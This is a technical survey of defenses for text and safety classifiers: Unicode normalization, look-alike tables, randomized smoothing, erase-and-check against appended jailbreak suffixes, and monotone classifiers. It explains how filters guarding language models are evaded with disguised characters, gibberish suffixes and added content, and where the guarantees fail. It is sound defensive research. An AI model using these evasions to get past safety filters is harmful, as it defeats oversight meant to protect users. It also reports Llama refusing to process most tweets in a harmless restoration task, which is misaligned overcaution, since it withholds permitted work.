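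None of the six tasks involves harmful content. The closest is probably classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, where clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.1% and robust accuracy was 80.7%. The 6.6% figure for plain BERT is also from 2020, and larger language models now handle misspelled text much better, at least when the misspellings weren't chosen to cause errors.

### Shuffled letters

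The same method worked better against an attacker who may rearrange a word's inner letters in any order. A search attack using such rearrangements lowered plain BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With the encoding, clean and robust accuracy were both 81.4%, so rearranging letters did not lower accuracy. Clean accuracy was only 4.8 points below plain BERT's.

Shuffling a word's inner letters is easier to defend against than typos, which create long chains because each edit produces words that the next edit can change again. However often someone shuffles "form", the result has the same first letter, last letter and letters between them, so the front end can use those three facts as the code. "Form" and "from" share a code, but "farm" has a different one.

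### Changes outside the typo model

Jones and colleagues' threat model includes doubling a letter, which Hosseini and colleagues did to fool Perspective. It excludes changing a word's first letter, editing a word twice or adding a space inside a word. Jones and colleagues expect their framework to extend to synonyms, since a designer could cluster those too, but they consider inserted sentences and rearranged syntax harder to handle. A free paraphrase can combine all of these changes.

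In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut one leading detector's catch rate on AI texts from 74% to 30%. Normalizing the characters afterward made no difference, because every character was already ordinary. The rates of two detectors trained as classifiers fell less, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%.

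### What each cleaning step removes

Unicode gives every character a number. Version 17.0 has 159,801 characters, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, and many of them look alike. For example, the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are identical in most fonts but have different numbers. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and replacing one Latin letter with its Cyrillic lookalike can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

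Unicode defines four normalization forms. Two of them, NFC and NFD, only standardize how equivalent text is stored, such as whether "é" is one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The other two, NFKC and NFKD, also remove what the Unicode Consortium calls compatibility distinctions. They turn the single character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i", a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, and the old long "ſ" into "s". None of the four turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters, so filters need further steps to match them.

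| Step | Removes | Leaves | Can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC | Full-width and styled letters, ligatures, superscripts | Letters from other alphabets, zero-width characters | Mathematics: 2⁵ becomes 25 |
| Stripping invisible characters | Zero-width spaces, direction marks | All visible changes | Persian spelling, some emoji |
| Look-alike table | Listed letters from other alphabets | Unlisted letters, and groups such as "rn" for "m" | Words written in those alphabets |
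| Stripping accents | Accents stacked on letters as clutter | Changes to the letters themselves | Spanish: "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus) |
| Collapsing spaces | Repeated spaces | A single space inside a word | Indentation in Python programs |

Shill and Nandi measured how well such steps restored detection. Stripping zero-width characters returned all nine detectors to within 1% of their original detection rates. It also cut one detector's false positive rate on human documents with inserted zero-width characters from 98% to 1%. Collapsing spaces restored detection to 90–100% of its original level, and replacing look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs restored it to 86–104%. Each step reversed only one kind of alteration, so a filter needs all of them.

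Unicode publishes a list of look-alikes with 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters. This larger table removed more of the substituted letters than the 47-pair table did, but it didn't improve detection overall. It also increased false positives on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, while the smaller table increased them for none. Shill and Nandi explain that the larger table maps many different characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital "I" becomes a lowercase "l". The larger table changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the smaller one.

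The blogger paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that Unicode's list of confusable characters exists to detect suspicious names, and that the standard warns against using it to normalize them. The list also conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters. For example, the list maps the long "ſ" to "f", which it looks like, while NFKC maps it to "s", which it stands for, so the result depends on which step runs first.

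A designer also has to decide whether to clean the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, originally cleaned both its training texts and the texts it checked. Its developers found that cleaning the training texts removed altered examples the detector could learn from, so they now clean only the texts it checks. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, trained BERT on encoded text.

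Both choices preserve the guarantee for every variant that the front end reverses, but they differ in how well the back end handles other inputs. Light cleaning leaves ordinary text almost unchanged, so a model trained on raw text can still process it, and training on altered examples may help when the cleaning misses something. Word clusters change ordinary text so much that the back end needs to train on the clustered text.

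*Adversarial Text Normalization*, a 2022 paper from Meta, similarly recommended cleaning text to handle character-level changes and retraining models to handle changes of meaning. The cleaning step took little computation and restored performance on hate speech and inference tasks after character-level changes.

### How complete a look-alike table can be

The most extensive comparison of cleaning tools is *Fire Extinguishers Full of Gasoline*, a benchmark that covers eight tools, six kinds of alteration, three classification tasks (including toxicity) and two language models. Its results appear in *Adversarial-Text Defense*, a documentation page for the text-cleaning library translit. The library is one of the tools tested, so its developers have an interest in the outcome.

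The benchmark's main measure is *exact match recovery*, the share of texts for which cleaning the altered version gives exactly the same result as cleaning the original. In the notation used for front ends, it directly measures how often the invariance a(x′) = a(x) holds.

The largest difference was between tools that convert letters by appearance and tools that convert them by sound. The Cyrillic letter "р" looks like a Latin "p" but sounds like an "r", so a tool that converts by sound turns a "paypal" disguised with that letter into "raypal". Tools that convert by sound recovered about half of the texts with look-alike letters, while translit recovered all of them. Unidecode, a popular tool that converts by sound, lowered accuracy on texts altered with invisible characters because it turned some of those characters into visible text.

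The perfect score came from a short list of 17 Cyrillic and 19 Greek letters. The library is now called disarm, and its developers have since tested it on 1,314 characters that Unicode's list maps to a single Latin letter. On this broader test, disarm recovered 63–68% of texts, compared with at most 19% for tools that convert by sound and 10% for NFKC alone.

The library handles about 95% of individual characters, but missing even one leaves a text only partly restored. If each text contained eight substitutions and the library had a 95% chance of reversing each one, it would fully restore only 66% of texts. The classifier may still label a partly restored text correctly, but the guarantee no longer applies.

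Many look-alikes aren't on Unicode's list. disarm's *Threat Model* cites a 2020 study that used deep learning to find thousands of them, and calculates that only about 11% of the letters the study found are on the list. It also cites a 2025 study of real phishing messages, in which looking up characters one at a time restored about 35% of disguised words, while a learned model that used the context restored about 96%. The developers therefore describe their library as one layer of a defense and don't count an unlisted look-alike as a bug.

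### Damage to other alphabets and languages

Most look-alike tables convert letters to Latin, which affects little besides disguised letters in an English message but changes ordinary words in a Russian one. Every letter in "сахар", the Russian word for sugar, has a Latin look-alike, so the table turns the word into Latin "caxap". Other Russian words end up half Latin and half Cyrillic. According to translit, converting Cyrillic text this way reduced a model built for Cyrillic to near-chance accuracy.

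The library can also convert look-alikes to Cyrillic, and its developers recommend converting toward whichever alphabet dominates the text. This protects a Russian message with a few Latin letters slipped in, but some words remain ambiguous. The Russian word "сор", meaning "litter", looks exactly like the English word "cop", and the characters don't show which one the writer meant. A front end that ignores context must therefore either merge the two words or leave a disguised "cop" in place. The developers list words written wholly in another alphabet among the disguises their library doesn't handle.

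Stripping accents causes similar damage within the Latin alphabet. In Polish, it turns "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard). Górski and colleagues exempted web addresses, email addresses and numbers from their Polish canonicalizer because a rule that turns digits back into letters would corrupt them.

Removing every invisible character is risky too. Persian uses a zero-width character to keep two letters within a word from joining, and some emoji are made of several characters joined by another zero-width character. A filter for English comments can delete both with little harm, but a multilingual filter may need different rules for each language. As an example from programming, paultendo notes in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* that the designers of Rust chose NFC over NFKC for names in programs because NFKC would merge symbols that mathematicians need to keep apart.

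### Restoring disguised hate speech with a language model

In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) tried using two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, instead of a fixed table to restore text containing look-alike characters. They had found new look-alikes in a collection of offensive tweets every year from 2009 to 2022, so any table would have needed regular updates.

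To measure how well disguised text could be restored, the researchers needed examples with known originals. They collected 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words from real tweets and inserted them into 29,846 other tweets. They then compared each restored tweet with its original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. On the held-out test tweets, the average similarity was 0.64 before restoration. GPT-4o-mini raised it to 0.96, and the best of four existing tools raised it to 0.78.

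They also ran four hate-speech classifiers on 700 real tweets containing look-alike characters, which people had restored by hand for comparison. The table gives the range of the classifiers' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The first column of scores is for the original classifiers, and the second is for classifiers trained further on tweets prepared in the same way.

| Text the classifier received | As released | After further training |
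|---|---|---|
| Disguised tweets | 0.24–0.52 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Restored by the four existing tools | At most 0.52 | At most 0.90 |
| Restored by GPT-4o-mini | 0.56–0.69 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Restored by people | 0.57–0.71 | 0.91–0.94 |

GPT-4o-mini's restorations were almost as useful to the classifiers as the human ones. The existing tools seem not to have helped without further training, but the study wasn't a fair test of fixed tables, because two of the four tools were NFC and NFKD, which leave Cyrillic letters unchanged, and the other two convert letters by sound. A table that converts them by appearance might have done much better. Further training on disguised tweets also recovered much of the loss without any cleaning, which fits the experience with *DeBERTa-ConPara*.

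A language model that restores text isn't a fixed component in the sense used here, because it isn't guaranteed to restore two disguised versions of a message identically. It also introduces errors. Both models sometimes replaced letters in swear words with asterisks, which hid words that a hate-speech classifier needs. With some sets of examples in the prompt, Llama refused to process many of the tweets, 95% in the worst case.

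Cooper and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed first step that replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore, then asked the language model to fill in the blanks. The underscores make the model's input exactly invariant to which look-alike the sender chose, even one that nobody has listed. But they also discard the character's shape, which is a useful clue, and similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.91. On the 700 real tweets, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Jones and colleagues faced the same tradeoff between stability and fidelity with typos.

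### When the filter and the model read different text

Comment filters protect human readers, who can easily read words spelled with look-alike letters. Language models differ in how well they can process such text, so when a filter protects a model, an altered request works only if the filter misclassifies it and the model can still interpret it.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, found that some models can read heavily corrupted text. To stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots, they inserted invisible characters after every character of the question. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 94.4% of the clean versions, 88.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and 70.6% with three. Qwen3-30B solved 95.6%, 57.5% and 2.2% of the same three versions.

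With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems with one inserted character, and 78.8% when the prompt included an example of how to restore the text. A low score on corrupted text therefore doesn't prove that a model can't read it.

Larger models lost less accuracy, which matters because developers often use a small model as the filter to save time and money. When Zhuo and colleagues split clean problems into single-character tokens, the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model they tested fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while that of the smallest fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. If filters behave the same way, a change that barely affects a large model could leave a small filter unable to interpret the request. However, they didn't test any filters, and solving mathematics problems is a different task from recognizing harmful requests.

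Normalization can reduce this mismatch. The simplest approach is to normalize only the filter's copy and pass the original to the model, so the model answers exactly what the user wrote, with accents, formulas and program code intact. But the filter and the model then receive different texts, and an attacker can exploit any difference that affects the filter's decision. With the earlier canonicalizer that turns "loot" into "lot", the filter would check a message about a "lot" while the model answered one about "loot".

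If the filter and the model both receive the normalized text, the filter classifies exactly what the model will read, and an attacker can't use anything that normalization removes. Disguises that normalization misses still reach both, and the model may decode them better than the filter does.

If the model receives the same cleaned text as the filter, the damage from cleaning affects the model's answers as well as the filter's verdicts. A user who asks for the value of 2⁵ would get an answer about 25, and a Russian speaker's question could reach the model half in Latin letters. Jones and colleagues' word clusters would be even less suitable, because the model would have to answer requests in which many different words had been replaced by one. The filter and the model can share cleaned text only if the cleaning preserves nearly all of the meaning.

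The order of the steps also matters, and any check has to come after the cleaning. If the filter checks the original text and the system then cleans it before passing it to the model, the cleaning can turn a request that neither the filter nor the model could read into one that the model can. disarm warns of a related problem with web pages, where NFKC can turn harmless full-width brackets into working HTML.

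A system can combine the two arrangements. Both the filter and the model receive text with only the mildest cleaning, such as NFC and the removal of invisible characters that the user's language doesn't need. The filter then also scores a second, thoroughly cleaned copy, and the system acts on the higher of the two scores:

f(x) = max( g(x), g(a(x)) ).

If x′ is a disguised version of x that the cleaning reverses, then a(x′) = a(x), so the disguise can't push f(x′) below g(a(x)), the score of the cleaned original. Cleaning that makes a harmful message look harmless doesn't lower its score, because the filter also scores the uncleaned copy. However, the filter has to run twice on every message, and a harmless message gets flagged if either copy looks harmful. For example, removing accents turns the Spanish "años" (years) into "anos" (anuses), which might get a harmless sentence flagged.

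## Certified defenses that wrap a learned classifier

Certified wrappers extend the idea of scoring both the original and a cleaned copy of a message. They make many altered copies of each input, run the classifier on all of them, and combine the verdicts with a rule simple enough to support a proof. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance which distinctions to discard, but the classifier has to stay accurate on the altered copies and usually has to run many times per input.

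### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* is the standard wrapper for images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and take the most common answer as the verdict.
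3. Estimate p, the probability that the classifier gives this answer on a noisy copy.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Changing the image by a distance less than R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) cannot alter the verdict. Here Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal curve, so a normally distributed value has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, and with σ = 0.25 the radius R is 0.25 · 1.28 ≈ 0.32. With the same σ and p = 0.6, the radius falls to about 0.06.

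Suppose an attacker changes the image by δ, which moves the center of the noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖. If that distance is small compared with σ, most of the copies could have come from either image. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, among all those with the same p, would lose the most votes from this shift. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of votes for the original answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With p = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ‖δ‖ = 0.25, the share falls from 90% to 61%, so the original answer keeps its majority. The share reaches 50% when ‖δ‖ equals R. Since the real classifier might be this worst case, nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

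Smoothing bounds the sensitivity of the learned part, which a stable front end can't do. Cohen and colleagues cite a later proof that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic the classifier is, so R is another form of the radius m/L. The argument also works if a designer adds the noise after a nonexpansive front end such as scattering, but at Su and Kempe's noise level of 0.1, p = 0.9 would give a radius of only 0.13.

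### What smoothing costs

A program can't compute p exactly for a neural network, so it estimates a lower bound from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the answer and 100,000 more to bound p with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The number of samples also limits the radius R. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

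A deployed filter needs only the verdict, which takes much less computation. With 100 copies, a verdict took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close on 12% of photographs, so the system abstained on them, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause abstentions by altering an image until its copies split almost evenly, so a safety filter would have to flag such images or send them to a human reviewer.

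Clean accuracy also falls, because the classifier has to recognize pictures through the noise. In 2019, the best model for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly and had a correct, certified verdict for 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that the certified figure at a radius of about 0.5 had reached 71% by 2023.

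These radii are small. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 color image by 8/255 produces a change of length 12, which is 24 times the radius of 0.5. The certificate still covers some concentrated changes that a limit of 8/255 per value excludes, such as changing a single value by half its range.

### Deleting parts of a text or program

Words have no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the choice of a distribution for "noisy prompts" an open problem for models that generate text. Classifiers can use random deletion instead. Huang and colleagues delete each element of a sequence independently with probability q, classify many of the resulting fragments, and take the majority. Their certificate uses *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. With two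 classes and an ordinary majority vote, the verdict withstands

r = log(3/2 − p) / log q

edits, rounded down.

The reason is easiest to see for replacements. If an attacker replaces r bytes of a file, random deletion removes all of them with probability qʳ, and the remaining fragment could equally have come from the original file. The attacker can therefore lower p by at most 1 − qʳ. With q = 0.995 and r = 128, deletion removes all the replaced bytes from 53% of fragments, so a classifier that gave every fragment of the original file the same label still gives that label to most fragments of the altered file. Huang and colleagues extend the argument to insertions and deletions by comparing the longest sequence that the two files share.

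The defense was tested on MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered its clean accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% and gave a median certified radius of 137 bytes. The formula allows at most 138 bytes at this deletion rate, so more than half the files had a radius close to the maximum. Deleting 99.9% raised the median to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. On a second collection of programs, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median radius of 68 bytes.

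A change of 128 bytes can matter, because when Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written malware rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. However, 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in their test, and a malware author can append megabytes. Huang and colleagues also tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits. Random deletion gave the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, so it often, but not always, helped beyond the certified radius.

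Lowering the share of votes needed to call a file malicious enlarges the certificate for malicious files, where it matters most. This adjustment raised their median certified radius to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to groups of program features instead of single bytes, to defend against malware that rewrites its own code.

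### Masking, and the problem of short messages

A related method, masking, replaces elements with blanks instead of deleting them. This keeps the sequence length fixed, so the certificate covers replacements but not insertions or deletions. Huang and colleagues found that deletion certified more files than masking at every radius when both methods removed the same share of bytes.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adapts masking to prompts for language models. It always keeps the tokens that give a prompt its structure, and samples k of the N tokens that carry its meaning. If an attacker changes R of those N tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of the changes is

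C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a message has 100 such tokens and each sample keeps 10. After six changes, 52% of samples are still clean, so a unanimous classifier keeps its majority. After seven, only 47% are clean and the proof fails.

The sample must also contain enough text to classify. Deleting 99.5% of a one-megabyte program leaves about 5,000 bytes, but the same rate leaves half a word, on average, of a 100-word message. At a 90% deletion rate, ten of the message's words remain on average, and the certificate covers at most six edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate while keeping an edit-distance certificate.

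Large certified radii aren't always desirable for text either. Huang and colleagues point out that "likes" and "hates" are one replacement apart, so if a sentiment classifier is certified to keep its label for a sentence containing one of them after any one-word replacement, it must mislabel one of the two versions. Tramèr and colleagues raised the same objection for handwritten digits.

### Networks with a bounded response to edits

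*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies a text classifier without sampling. It presents LipsLev, a convolutional network that reads one character at a time and whose score can change only by a limited amount per edit. The radius m/L here becomes m/G edits, rounded down, where m is the winning class's lead and G is the most that one edit can reduce that lead.

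To find G, the method multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. Edit distance doesn't apply between layers, where the data are sequences of vectors, so the method uses a generalization that measures each inserted, deleted or replaced vector by its size. Each layer's constant can then be computed from its weights. During training, the method divides every layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1. A lead of 2.7 therefore guarantees the verdict against any two character edits.

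The certificate takes one run of the network to compute and holds with certainty, whereas a smoothing certificate holds only with high probability. The table gives results for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit on each task.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Movie-review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
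| Long movie reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The proof misses much of the network's robustness. On AG-News, checking every possible single edit showed that the network classified 62.1% of texts correctly under all of them, but the proof certified only 38.8%. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, while the proof took 0.01 seconds.

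Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from limiting the Lipschitz constant. In a validation experiment on SST-2, a normally trained version of the network had a constant of 129 and reached 87.2% clean accuracy, but none of its predictions were certified against even one edit. With the constant held at 1, clean accuracy was 66.6%, only 11 points above that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

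Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant in general. They also usually take tokens as input, and changing one character can change how the text is split into tokens. A July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still presents LipsLev as the method for text.

### Erase-and-check

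Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a certificate for filters that screen requests to a language model. They considered attacks that leave the harmful request intact and add a string of tokens, often gibberish, chosen by a program to fool the filter or the model. Without protection, their filter, based on the small language model DistilBERT, detected every harmful test prompt before the attack and none after the attack had added 20 tokens.

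Their defense, *erase-and-check*, sets a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. In its simplest form, it checks the whole prompt and then the versions missing the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to d. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version:

F(x) = max( h(x), h(x₋₁), …, h(x₋d) ).

Here x₋ᵢ is the prompt without its last i tokens, and h is 1 if the filter flags a text and 0 otherwise.

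Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends up to d tokens. One of the erased versions is missing exactly those tokens, so it is P itself, which the filter flags. So h(P) = 1 implies F(P + α) = 1 for every suffix α of at most d tokens. As with exact invariance, the proof does not depend on how sensitive the learned filter is.

The share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter catches is therefore also a certified detection rate, and measuring it doesn't require any attacks. The rate was 92% on 520 prompts when the language model Llama 2 was the filter. DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had trained on similar prompts, caught all 120 prompts in its test set. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes erase-and-check as certifying that harmful prompts with short suffixes are "always detected". That is too strong, because the guarantee doesn't cover prompts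 that the filter misses without a suffix, as Llama 2 did in 8% of cases.

A majority vote over the same versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, because the versions that still contain part of the suffix might all look harmless. Flagging the prompt on a single detection certifies suffixes of up to d tokens, but gives up any guarantee for harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. This argument is reasonable for a chat, but less so when the prompt includes a web page or an email that somebody else wrote.

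### How many checks erase-and-check needs

The procedure can also handle tokens in other positions, but the number of versions grows quickly. The table shows how many texts the filter has to check, including the original, when the attacker may add up to 20 tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | 35-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 511 | 19,811 |
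| Scattered anywhere | About 29 billion | About 3 × 10⁴¹ |

Kumar and colleagues tested prompts of only 8 to 33 tokens. With DistilBERT, protecting against one inserted block took about 0.3 seconds per prompt on a single graphics processor. The time hardly changed as d rose from 10 to 30, probably because the harmless prompts averaged 14 tokens and had little left to erase. Protecting against scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six.

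The paper also tests faster versions that give up the certificate. Checking a random 30% of the shortened texts caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds. Another version repeatedly erased the token whose removal most increased the harm score, and caught 94% after nine rounds. The attack targeted the underlying filter rather than these procedures, so an attack designed against them might do better.

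### How false positives grow

Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and the checks are independent, 21 checks would wrongly flag 19% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99²¹), and 511 checks would wrongly flag over 99%.

In practice, the checks aren't independent, because neighboring versions share almost all their words. Removing the last word from a prompt about Halloween traditions doesn't change its topic, so a filter that misclassifies one version may misclassify several. With a 1% error rate on each version, the overall rate would stay at 1% if the errors always occurred together, and it can't exceed 21% in any case.

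Shortening can also raise the error rate itself. "How do I kill my neighbor's weeds?" is a gardening question, but without its ending it becomes "How do I kill my neighbor". To counter this, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a text was too short or incomplete.

The defense passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the classifier and 98% with DistilBERT when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, on topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie, and few were long enough to produce 20 shortened versions. The DistilBERT test also used only 120 harmless prompts, and two false positives in 120 are compatible with a true false positive rate of almost 6%.

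The certificate doesn't cover changes to the request itself, such as a synonym, a misspelling or a fictional framing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested fluent attacks with no removable part and found that the attack success rate was the same no matter how many tokens erase-and-check removed.

### Certified guardrails from 2025 and 2026

Some harmful posts combine a picture and a caption that are each harmless alone. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to filters for such posts. The method randomizes the words and adds Gaussian noise to the picture, then certifies that the verdict on the pair will stay the same if a limited number of tokens change and the picture changes by a limited amount at the same time.

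Separate certificates for the text and the picture wouldn't be enough. Suppose 90% of noisy copies get the verdict "unsafe", and the worst permitted change to either part alone lowers this to 60%. Each certificate would be valid, but both changes together might push the share below half. Delattre and colleagues derived the worst combined effect, which a program can find by solving for a single threshold. They also tried a method that randomly samples parts of the text and picture separately. It certified none of the memes whose harm lay only in the combination of the two, because the samples rarely preserved that combination.

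Their filter doesn't need a majority to flag a post. If it flags whenever the share of "unsafe" verdicts exceeds τ, the radius for changes to the picture alone becomes

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 0.32 to 0.64. But the filter then flags a harmless post if the classifier labels more than 10% of its noisy copies unsafe.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) revises the certificate for SmoothLLM, which makes random character changes to copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the language model's responses. The original certificate assumed that changing at least k characters of an attacker's suffix always breaks the attack. The revised one allows the attack to survive such changes with probability ε, estimated from validation data. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee depends on future attacks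 being as fragile as those in the data, which erase-and-check does not require.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) examined three toxicity classifiers they had built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected each model's internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts, drew boxes around them, and calculated the lowest score in each box. Because the last layer takes a weighted sum, the lowest score is always at a corner and easy to find. In every configuration, the boxes contained points the classifier would label harmless.

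This doesn't prove that anyone could evade the classifiers. A box in BERT's 768 dimensions has about 10²³¹ corners, and most are probably far from the representation of any real text. Kezins and colleagues couldn't convert the points back into prompts. When they modeled the toxic texts as Gaussian clouds, certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives. Even full coverage wouldn't guarantee that a classifier catches an edited text, since the edit might move it outside the cloud.

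Filters without certificates can use much less compute. *From Models to Services* reports that an improved version of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's learned filters for requests and responses, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to compute. If a filter uses 1% as much compute as the model it protects, 21 checks add 21%, which is similar to that 23.7%. If it uses 10%, they add 210%.

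### Comparison with fixed encodings

| Method | What the proof guarantees | Changes covered | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for all listed variants | Identical verdict | Any number of listed edits | 1 per verdict |
| Gaussian smoothing | Same verdict, with high probability | Any pixel changes shorter than R | 100–10,000 per verdict, 100,000 to certify |
| Random deletion | Same verdict, with high probability | Any edits, up to r | About 1,000 to certify |
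| LipsLev | Same verdict | Any character edits, usually one or two | 1 per verdict |
| Erase-and-check, suffix form | A flagged prompt stays flagged | Up to d tokens added at the end | d + 1 per verdict |

A fixed encoding protects against specific kinds of edit, while smoothing and LipsLev protect against a limited number of edits. If a sender replaces every "a" with a look-alike character, a table that maps the look-alike back to "a" reverses every replacement, but a certificate for an edit distance of two doesn't cover more than two of them. The table may fail on a single change that it doesn't list, which the certificate would still cover.

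On SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences, Jones and colleagues' word clusters kept 80.7% robust accuracy against one typo in every word, while LipsLev's certified robust accuracy was 18.7% against one edit in the whole sentence. The comparison favors the clusters, which used BERT as their back end and didn't have to withstand changes to a word's first or last letter. But LipsLev's exact robust accuracy, found by exhaustive checking, was only 45.2%, so the looseness of its certified bound accounts for less than half of the gap.

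The methods also differ in which inputs they protect. A designer knows before deployment which variants share a code, and the guarantee applies to all of them. A smoothing radius depends on how confidently the classifier recognizes a particular input, so borderline cases get little or no protection. When an altered image arrives, the filter also can't determine the relevant radius, because it would need the original image, which it doesn't have. Smoothing certificates are therefore mainly useful for measuring a filter on test data.

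A fixed encoding can be combined with a certified wrapper, for example by cleaning each character separately with a canonicalizer and then running erase-and-check on the cleaned text. An attacker who disguises the letters of a harmful request and appends gibberish defeats either defense alone if the filter doesn't recognize the disguised request. Together, the defenses recover the cleaned request if the canonicalizer reverses every disguised letter and the cleaned suffix has at most d tokens. The filter then flags the message if it would have flagged the cleaned request alone. The canonicalizer runs only once, so the combination takes little more compute than erase-and-check alone.

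## Security classifiers whose score cannot fall when content is added

Certificates that hold only up to a fixed number of edits give little protection when an attacker can add unlimited content, as malware authors and spammers often can. A monotone classifier needs no such limit, because adding content never lowers its harm score.

### How harmless content outweighs harmful content

Most classifiers count evidence both for and against flagging an input. Suppose a spam filter adds 3 points for "lottery" and 2 for "wire transfer", subtracts 1 for each ordinary office word such as "meeting", and flags messages with at least 2 points. A message with both spam terms scores 5. If the sender adds four office words, the score falls to 1 and the message gets through, even though it still contains both spam terms.

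*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces evasion by added content back to 2005, when Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek got past spam filters by adding "good words" typical of legitimate email. The attack has since worked in other fields. For example, it lowered the scores of PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, cite a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading PDF detectors only added content. They argue that attackers have no reason to try anything harder while adding content is easy and works. A defense that stops only additions would therefore still make evasion harder.

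### The monotonicity theorem

As before, P ≤ P′ means that permitted changes can turn program P into P′. For two lists of feature values, u ≤ v means that no value in u is higher than the corresponding value in v. The theorem needs one condition on the front end a and one on the back end g:

- Permitted changes never lower a feature: if P ≤ P′, then a(P) ≤ a(P′).
- Higher features never lower the score: if u ≤ v, then g(u) ≤ g(v).

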